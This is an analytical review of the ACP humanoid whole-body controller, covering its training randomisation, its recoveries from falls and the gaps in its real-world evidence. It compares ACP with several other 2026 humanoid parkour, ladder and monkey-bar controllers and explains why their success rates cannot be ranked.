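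| Zero angle of each joint | ±0.6°, or ±1.7° at the ankles | Imperfect calibration |
| Joint-control gains | ±10% | Motors that respond more or less strongly |
| Command delay | 0 to 20 ms | Time for computing and communication |
| Joint-angle readings | ±0.6° | Sensor noise |
| Planner's terrain heights | Random error with a standard deviation of 3 cm | Noise in the map |
| Position in the map | Up to 5 cm off and 50 to 100 ms late | Drift and delay in the position estimate |
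| Goal direction | ±11° | Error in the estimated heading |

The friction coefficient is the largest sideways force a contact can take before slipping, divided by the force pressing the surfaces together. A foot starts to slide on a slope of about 17 degrees when the coefficient is 0.3, and about 50 degrees when it is 1.2. The simulated ground also has a friction value, fixed at 1.0, but the list does not include how the simulator combines the two. If it multiplies them, training covered the whole range from 0.3 to 1.2. If it averages them, the lowest value in training was 0.65, which is much less slippery than 0.3.

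A delay of 20 milliseconds is one control step. A knee turning at 5 radians a second moves almost 6 degrees in that time, so a command that was right when the network computed it may arrive too late. A policy trained without delay can overcorrect and make the robot shake.

Each simulated robot keeps the same physical properties throughout a training stage, but the height of the map shifts from one attempt to the next. The last stage had 8,400 robots with slightly different bodies. The tracker has no input for friction or mass, but it can detect some of their effects from the last five steps of proprioception. A heavier torso, for example, makes the knees sag further below their commanded angles.

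The list leaves out some conditions that a robot will meet on a real ladder, such as rungs that bend or a ladder that shifts under the robot's weight. It includes noise and drift in the terrain heights, but not rungs missing from the map or boxes that appear where there are none. The mapping network trained on faults of this kind, but the planner and tracker had little training in handling any that get past it.

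### Falls, slips and second attempts

He and colleagues also show several things going wrong on the real robot.

**Standing up on uneven ground.** The robot tries to get up, fails and tries again until it stands. The networks receive only the last tenth of a second of input, so they have no record of the failed attempt. Retrying doesn't require one, because the controller still produces the movements for getting up while the robot is on the ground. The next attempt starts from a slightly different posture, which may be enough for it to work.

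**A missed landing.** The robot jumps down, fails to land properly and falls. It gets up and continues.

WATTBA attributes one of the robot's falls to an error in the height map, which made the robot misjudge its surroundings and tip over. The robot again gets up and walks on. Getting up on fairly level ground probably depends much more on joint angles and tilt than on the map, so a bad map need not prevent it.

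On the ladder, the robot gets a knee stuck in one case and slips down from a rung in another. It works itself free and repeatedly tries to climb onto the platform.

The controller receives no touch-sensor data, but it does receive the joint angles and its own previous commands. If it commands the stuck knee to bend and the angle hardly changes, that is a sign that something is in the way. On some training terrains, the robot also lost reward when a limb pushed harder sideways than downwards, as a foot does when it catches on the front of a step.

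Falls are hard for contact planning. In *Embrace Contacts*, Zhuang and Zhao (2025) note that when any part of a robot's body may touch the ground, the order of contacts is so unpredictable that model-based control can hardly plan ahead in real time. ACP avoids some of this difficulty by planning for only nine body parts. But a robot on its back also rests on its shoulders and upper torso, which the planner doesn't cover, so the tracker has to handle those contacts without a plan.

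### How emergent the recoveries are

He and colleagues call the recoveries "emergent" and argue that the policy can produce corrections beyond those in its demonstrations. The term is fair in the sense that the motion data contained no clip of a robot freeing its knee from a ladder or getting up after a bad landing, and the paper describes no separate recovery program.

The robot's training included getting up from its front and its back, first with motion clips of people getting up and later without them. In the later practice, it earned a reward of 0.8 (a weight of 40 times the step length of 0.02 seconds) at every step in which its pelvis rose faster than 10 centimetres a second or was already within 20 centimetres of the target height. Lying still earned none of this reward, while even an attempt that ended in another fall earned some on the way up, so it is not very surprising that the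 robot keeps trying.

The ladder recoveries go further than getting up, but they may not go much beyond what the robot met in training.

Simulated robots must have slipped and caught their knees many times while practising on ladders. A stuck robot earned no reward for progress until it moved towards the goal again, so RL reinforced whatever movements freed it. Runs that succeeded after a slip could also enter the planner's buffer. The corrections do not appear in the 13.2 minutes of motion, but similar ones probably occurred in simulation.

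Falls from boxes and platforms are harder to judge because the paper doesn't list the failure conditions that could end a training attempt early. If a fall ended the attempt, the robot learned to jump down and to get up separately, and combining them on the real robot went beyond its training. If the attempt continued after a fall, the robot may have practised this sequence in training.

A fairly simple simulation experiment would help by comparing how often the finished policy and the policy from before the third stage recover from the same awkward postures. If only the finished policy recovered, the recoveries would have come from goal-reaching practice and not from the clips.

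### What the demonstrations can prove

A successful run on hardware shows that the robot can do a task at least once. That is significant for a ladder climb, because the laser map, the position estimate, both networks and the motors all have to work together on one small onboard computer, and a serious error in any of them could end the climb.

It proves very little about reliability, because nobody outside the team knows how many attempts came before the one in the picture. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

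$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The demonstrations can't rule out a low success rate for ACP, because a robot that succeeds only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one good run in ten attempts. There is no evidence that ACP is this unreliable.

The failures shown include at least two falls by the real robot, but without the number of attempts, we can't tell whether it falls once in five attempts or once in five hundred.

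The recoveries have the same problem, because He and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate recovery. The robot did get back into a position to continue after each of these mishaps, as WATTBA reports, but a fall from which it never got up would not have belonged among the examples. WATTBA also notes that the system's real-world success rate has yet to be measured.

The simulated rate of 92.5% can't substitute for one measured on the real robot, because it comes from other courses, with sensor noise, delays and variations in physics switched off. The real rate could be higher on an easy staircase and much lower on a ladder with a poor map. The distance between planned and actual contacts was also measured only in simulation, so how accurately the real hands and feet land is unknown.

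Even a trial of 30 ladder climbs would have helped. If the robot had succeeded in 27 of them, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 74% to 97%, which is wide but enough to rule out a robot that usually fails. Such trials are feasible, since an earlier ETH Zurich robot with four legs and hooks for gripping rungs climbed ladders in 90% of real-world cases, according to Inspenet, a news site for the energy industry.

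### Narrow spaces

The claim that the robot can pass through narrow spaces goes further than the evidence, and WATTBA's article doesn't make it. He and colleagues mention crawling through confined spaces in their introduction, but as an example of why whole-body movement is useful. Their terrain lists contain no tunnel, low ceiling or bar to duck under, and none of the six linked runs includes one. The crawling they describe is on top of boxes, with open space above the robot.

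ACP is poorly suited to low passages, because the height map would show them as solid blocks. The map can show a narrow passage that is open above as two high walls with a low floor between them, and the training terrain included stairs with side walls. The paper doesn't give the distance between those walls, so they may have left plenty of room. In a tight gap, the 10-centimetre spacing of the height scan would be a handicap, and the position estimate can add an error of several centimetres. The contact plan also specifies only where the body should touch something, so it can't mark a wall that a shoulder should avoid.

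Other humanoids have shown such movements. Xinhua's *From balancing to crawling* (2026) describes an X2 robot from the Chinese company AGIBOT crossing narrow posts and then crawling under a low barrier. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot navigates complex terrain on the fly* (2026) describes AGIBOT's A3 Ultra squeezing sideways through narrow gaps. Both are short news items that give no success rates, and they concern different robots with different controllers.

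*TANGO* (Shah, 2026) is a closer comparison because its system also runs on a G1. The system takes camera images and a written instruction, such as where to go in a room, and controls 29 joints. Its training movements came from a program that planned collision-free routes and adjusted the arms, torso and steps to fit between obstacles. So the G1's body can move through cluttered rooms, but ACP was trained to find support instead.

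### Other limits

ACP handles only the ground between the robot and a nearby goal. If a wall too high to climb is in the way, the goal command still points straight at the wall, and the system doesn't plan a route around it. To address this, He and colleagues suggest adding a planner that understands the larger surroundings and chooses the goals.

The robot cannot hang from a bar or use holds above its head. The contact plan also cannot distinguish between some movements through the air, such as a backflip and a vertical jump.

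Moving objects is also outside ACP's scope. The planner can choose a point on a box for a hand, but it treats the box as part of the ground and has no output for where the box should go. The listed training terrains include no loose supports, so a box that slides when the robot leans on it would be a new situation, even if the robot were only climbing it.

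## How other humanoid controllers handle the same obstacles

Several other humanoid controllers published in 2026 climb, vault and cross small footholds. ACP's measured tests included only one other controller, MGMT, so the evidence about the rest comes from their own papers. Each group chose its own terrain and definition of success, but some of their experiments are directly relevant to ACP's design choices.

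### PHP: joining recorded skills

A person running at a wall adjusts the last few steps to take off at the right distance, but a recording of one climb contains only one such approach. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (PHP), created more approaches with motion matching, a technique from video games. A program describes every frame of the recordings with 27 numbers, which cover the body's path over the next second, the positions and velocities of the feet, and the body's velocity. To continue a movement, it finds the stored frame that best fits the present one:

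$$i^\star=\arg\min_i\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}_i\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ describes the current pose and the desired path, and $\mathbf{x}_i$ describes frame $i$. The program continues from frame $i^\star$ and smooths the transition. It always goes from walking or running to a skill and back. Starting 3.9 metres from the obstacle rather than 4.8, for example, makes the robot arrive with a different leg in front.

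Wu and colleagues then trained an expert policy for each skill to follow the joined movements, and a single "student" network to reproduce the experts' actions. The student uses a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever each pixel shows. The user sets only a walking speed and direction, and the network determines whether the robot steps, climbs or vaults.

A real G1 climbed a 1.25-metre wall, 96% of its own height, in 3.63 seconds and vaulted over obstacles at about 3 metres a second. It also completed multi-obstacle courses lasting 48 and 60 seconds, and adjusted when people moved obstacles by about half a metre during a run. The ACP paper doesn't give the heights of its boxes, but ACP's goal reward stops at speeds above 2 metres a second.

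Like the ACP paper, the PHP paper gives success rates only for simulation. At commanded speeds of both 1 and 2 metres a second, the robot crossed 36-centimetre obstacles in 100% of trials, 58-centimetre ones in 99% and 76-centimetre ones in 95%.

### LLP: growing a skill from one video

In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (LLP), Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a smaller robot built by their company, Light Origins. The robot is 90 centimetres tall, weighs 18.9 kilograms and has a depth camera on its chest. It learned to walk from rewards alone, without recordings.

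Each whole-body skill began with a short internet video of a person. The researchers placed a virtual obstacle where the person's hands and feet made contact, and trained a simulated robot to copy the movement. The program then used the robot's successful run as the new reference, raised it and the obstacle by 5 to 10 centimetres, and trained again. Repeating this turned a climb onto a 45-centimetre box into a set of climbs onto boxes of up to 75 centimetres.

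One network then learned to imitate the walking policy and all the skill policies. It was trained to switch between them in scenes that mixed obstacles with open ground, and finally to work from camera input.

In simulation, with 500 trials per setting, the robot climbed 60-centimetre boxes in 99.2% of trials, 70-centimetre boxes in 90.0% and 75-centimetre boxes in 33.4%. It crossed stepping stones and beams in 99.9%. The real robot vaulted, climbed, crossed stepping stones and a plank bridge, and used outdoor stairs. It also climbed a sloping obstacle of a shape it hadn't trained on. The paper gives no success rates for the real robot.

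### The ACP paper's own comparison

He and colleagues compare ACP with these two systems in a table of capabilities, which comes to this:

| Capability | PHP | LLP | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet only, small separate supports | Not shown | Shown | Shown |
| Feet only, broad supports | Not shown | Shown | Shown |
| Whole body, small separate supports | Not shown | Not shown | Shown |
| Whole body, broad supports | Shown | Shown | Shown |
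| Combinations of terrain | Not shown | Limited | Shown |
| No manual data augmentation | No | No | Yes |
| No manual design of transitions | No | No | Yes |
| Length of motion data | 9.4 min | Not given | 13.2 min |

They point out that "not shown" doesn't mean a system can't do something, but some of the entries still underrate PHP.

The most clearly unreasonable entry is "not shown" for combinations of terrain, since PHP's real robot ran courses with several obstacles in a row. "Limited" would be reasonable, because those obstacles were all boxes or walls. The entry for feet on broad supports is also doubtful. The ACP paper's list for this category includes walking, turning and walk-up platforms, and PHP's robot walks, runs and steps onto a 36-centimetre platform.

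The ACP paper's category for the whole body on small supports includes climbing ladders and vaulting over walls 20 centimetres thick. PHP vaulted over an obstacle half a metre long, and LLP's simulated boxes were at least that deep. These obstacles are all thicker than ACP's walls, so both entries are defensible. Ladders are the more important difference, because neither PHP nor LLP reports climbing one.

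LLP's "limited" entry for combinations is well founded. Chen and colleagues report worse behaviour when obstacles overlap or follow each other closely, as they do in several of ACP's simulated courses. The entry on transitions is more debatable. LLP learns from rewards when to switch, and the robot follows no programmed rule for it. During training, however, the researchers set a trigger position in front of each obstacle, where one part of the reward changes from favouring natural walking to favouring the skill.

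The comparison also depends on which rows the table includes. Rows for speed, wall height or obstacles that move during a run would have favoured PHP, and one for working without an estimate of the robot's position would have favoured LLP. The table fairly shows the breadth of ACP's skills, particularly on ladders, but not which controller is best.

### Ladders and monkey bars, with trials counted

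The best hardware evidence on ladders comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LadderMan*. They recorded one person climbing one ladder, then trained a separate expert for each of many ladder shapes. The experts had to copy the person's leg movements closely but could move the arms more freely, and they were rewarded for placing their hands and feet at set points on the rungs. A single policy then learned from the experts and from its own practice. It controls a G1 using a depth camera, and the user only chooses whether the robot climbs up or down.

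A second network, already trained to estimate depth from pairs of images, cleans up the camera's view. Zhao and colleagues tested the system, and versions without some of its parts, ten times on each of three real ladders:

| Version | Ladder A | Ladder B | Ladder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9/10 | 6/10 | 7/10 |
| No reinforcement learning when combining the experts | 2/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
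| No depth-estimation network | 3/10 | 0/10 | 2/10 |
| No training with everything but the rungs hidden | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

The full system succeeded in 22 of 30 trials, or 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 86%. Thirty trials are too few to tell whether ladder B was harder than ladder A, but enough to show that removing parts of the system affected the results. The robot took about 3.4 seconds per rung, compared with 3.2 seconds for two people.

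In simulation, the same policy succeeded more than 95% of the time on ladders at 55 to 65 degrees with rungs 24 to 28 centimetres apart. Ladder C is within that range, at 64.8 degrees and 25.5 centimetres, but the real robot failed on it in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate had been 95%, the chance of three or more failures would have been about 1%. A policy that does well in simulation can therefore do substantially worse on real ladders, which is a good reason for caution about ACP's climbs without a success count.

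Ongan and colleagues found the opposite on monkey bars, where their robot did better in reality than in simulation. The robot, a PM-01 with hooks for hands, completed 14 of 15 real runs but only 70% to 90% of simulated ones, depending on the height of the bars. The simulated test was deliberately made difficult, with a different physics program from the one used in training and a more detailed model of the laser scanner's errors. All the simulated failures happened during the jump up to the bars. With only ten trials at each height, the difference could be chance.

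Training used no recordings of people. Three expert policies, one each for jumping up, swinging and jumping down, learned using the exact positions of the bars. A single policy then learned all three skills from the laser points.

Ongan and colleagues also had to simulate the battery. The jump used up to 2.1 kilowatts and pulled the voltage from a nominal 51 volts down to 34.7. Before they added a penalty for such drops, the jump drew enough current to make the robot's electronics cut out. ACP's list of training variations includes no battery model. ACP's robot doesn't have to jump to an overhead bar, but a low battery could still weaken a climb or a vault.

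### Copying an operator and avoiding contact

*GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that makes a robot follow movements supplied by a person or another program without falling, including on steps and chairs. The controller has no camera or laser scanner, so it infers what the robot is touching from the recent behaviour of its joints. ACP's tracker has a similar job, but it receives contact points and a height scan instead of a movement.

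A useful part of the design deals with commands that make no sense in the current place, such as sitting down where there is no chair. The controller turns each command into a list of 64 numbers, $\mathbf{z}$, and predicts several clusters of commands that would be reasonable next. It picks the cluster that best fits the command and measures the distance $M$ from its centre $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, scaled by how widely the cluster spreads. If $M$ is greater than 3, it pulls the command back:

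$$\mathbf{z}^\star=\boldsymbol{\mu}+\frac{3}{M}\,(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

A command at a distance of 6 therefore moves halfway towards the centre. The robot follows as much of the command as the controller estimates is feasible, rather than freezing.

The controller learned from three motion collections totaling about 2,188 hours. A program searched them for moments when something other than the floor seemed to be supporting people, and rebuilt the missing steps and seats. It found 72.6 hours of such movement, about 330 times as much as all of ACP's motion data.

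In simulation, the G1 followed 81.3% of 150 new terrain movements without falling, compared with 18.7% for the best of three other systems. Cheng and colleagues say general-purpose trackers like those three are typically trained only on flat ground, so the large gap is unsurprising. The simulated robot also got up from fallen positions and resumed the movement in 135 of 136 clips (99.3%). There is no comparable count for ACP's recoveries. On real hardware, a G1 crossed terrain while copying an operator's live movements.

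Two other systems try to avoid contact. TANGO, which follows written instructions through cluttered rooms, has to keep the arms and torso clear of furniture. Its developers report that it avoids collisions better than earlier methods, both in simulation and in real rooms. *Collision-Free Humanoid Traversal in Cluttered Indoor Scenes* (2026) describes Click-and-Traverse, a system in which the user clicks on a goal and the robot finds its way there between obstacles. Its policy receives a description of where the obstacles are relative to the body, so it doesn't have to infer this from images.

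A hand touching a table would be a failure for these systems, but ACP might have planned that contact. A robot working in a house would need to both avoid contact and use it, since it might have to lean on a table without knocking over the lamp on it.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The most prominent figures describe very different achievements:

| System | Result | What the robot had to do | Setting |
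|---|---|---|---|
| ACP | 92.5% | Cross one of eight mixed courses | Simulation |
| PHP | 95% | Cross one 76 cm obstacle and continue for 1.5 m | Simulation |
| LLP | 90.0% | Climb a 70 cm box | Simulation |
| LadderMan | 22 of 30 | Climb one of three ladders | Real robot |
| Ongan and colleagues | 14 of 15 | Jump up to bars, swing along them and jump down | Real robot |
| GigaBrain-WBC-0.5 | 81.3% | Follow a supplied movement over terrain | Simulation |

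PHP's 95% isn't directly comparable with ACP's 92.5%, because it covers one obstacle at a time, whereas each ACP course combines several. GigaBrain-WBC-0.5 has the lowest percentage among the simulated results, but its robot couldn't sense the terrain before touching it and had to follow someone else's movement.

The simulated conditions also differ, and a controller can score higher simply because its simulation had fewer disturbances. Ongan and colleagues added a detailed model of their scanner's faults, while He and colleagues switched off sensor noise, delays and variations in physics.

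The LLP paper shows how hard it is to compare results from different robots. Its main table lists LLP's 99.2% success rate on a 60-centimetre box in the same row as 95% for PHP on a 76-centimetre box and 96.2% for MGMT on an 80-centimetre box. Chen and colleagues divided each box's height by the robot's height, which gives about 67% for LLP, 58% for PHP and 62% for MGMT. This is better than comparing centimetres, but it doesn't account for motor strength, approach speed or how success is defined. Another row pairs an LLP vault with a PHP result that seems to come from a climb.

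The PHP paper reports a success rate of 95% in one table and 90% in another for what appears to be the same task, a 76-centimetre obstacle at 2 metres a second.

ACP, PHP and LadderMan could be compared fairly because all three run on the G1. Zhao and colleagues promise to release their code and trained models, and the slope and rung spacing of their ladder C fall within ACP's training range. But its rungs are only 30 centimetres long, while ACP trained on rungs of 1 to 2 metres, and shorter rungs leave a robot less room to climb off-centre. The rungs are also 20 centimetres wide, more like steps, so ACP's 10-centimetre scan would be very unlikely to miss them. Even with the same robot and ladder, the result would depend partly on which controller had trained on ladders most like the one used in the test.

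### What the experiments do tell us about design

Comparisons within a paper are more informative than comparisons between papers, because the researchers keep the robot and task the same and change one part of the system. The most consistent finding is that training has to combine imitation with practice that rewards success.

When PHP's student only imitated its experts, it crossed the 76-centimetre obstacle at 1 metre a second in 3% of trials instead of 95%. It put its hands in the right place but didn't pull hard enough. The decisive pull lasts only a few control steps, so imitation hardly penalises a pull that is slightly too weak, while RL penalises the failed climb. LLP's success on stepping stones rose from 34.6% to 99.9% with a final round of RL, and LadderMan did much worse on real ladders without it. ACP's large gain from practice on new terrain fits this pattern and is probably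 not specific to contact planning.

**Amount of motion data.** ACP's 13.2 minutes of motion data is not unusual. PHP used 9.4 minutes, of which only 66 seconds covered parkour skills and the rest was walking and running. LadderMan used one climb, and the monkey-bar policy used no recordings. How a system extends a few examples to many situations matters more than the amount of data. With the same recordings but without motion matching, PHP crossed the 76-centimetre obstacle in at most 7% of trials. LLP's skills failed on higher obstacles when trained on a single reference.

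PHP and LLP create this variety by making more reference movements, while ACP has the robot practise on altered terrain. Both approaches work, but ACP's saves the effort of producing a suitable movement for every obstacle. That should matter more as the number of obstacle types grows, though nobody has measured the difference in effort.

**Transitions.** Chen and colleagues found that LLP needed extra training on mixed scenes to switch between skills. A network trained on flat-ground walking and the separate skills never managed the switch, and adding rough-terrain walking raised success to only 33%. With training on mixed scenes, it reached 98% in 100 trials. ACP had no such stage, yet it often crossed pairs of terrains it had only practised separately. One likely reason is that a single tracker learned all of ACP's skills from the start, with the same kind of command for each, whereas LLP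 had to merge separately trained policies. Neither paper tests this explanation.

ACP is based on He and colleagues' argument that contacts help carry a movement over to a new shape, and LadderMan gives that argument some independent support. For LadderMan, Zhao and colleagues trained experts for three ladder shapes from a single recording. The experts learned all three when they were rewarded for touching the right points on the rungs, but learned only the recorded ladder without those rewards. However, a program placed those contact points using the ladder's exact dimensions.

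**Camera or laser scanner.** A depth camera doesn't require a map or an estimate of the robot's position, but it covers a narrow area. LLP's camera can lose sight of an obstacle when the robot leans forward, so its network needs memory. Without it, success on stepping stones fell to zero. Losing sight of the obstacle also made the 75-centimetre box difficult. The camera version climbed it 33.4% of the time, compared with 98.6% for a version given perfect terrain heights. Wu and colleagues warn that at high speed, PHP's short-range camera may detect an obstacle too late.

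ACP's full-circle scanner and lasting map largely avoid this problem, but they depend on an accurate position estimate. Zhao and colleagues argue that height maps struggle with thin rungs. ACP's climbs on a real ladder show that this difficulty can be overcome, but there are no counted trials of its map, compared with 30 for LadderMan's camera.
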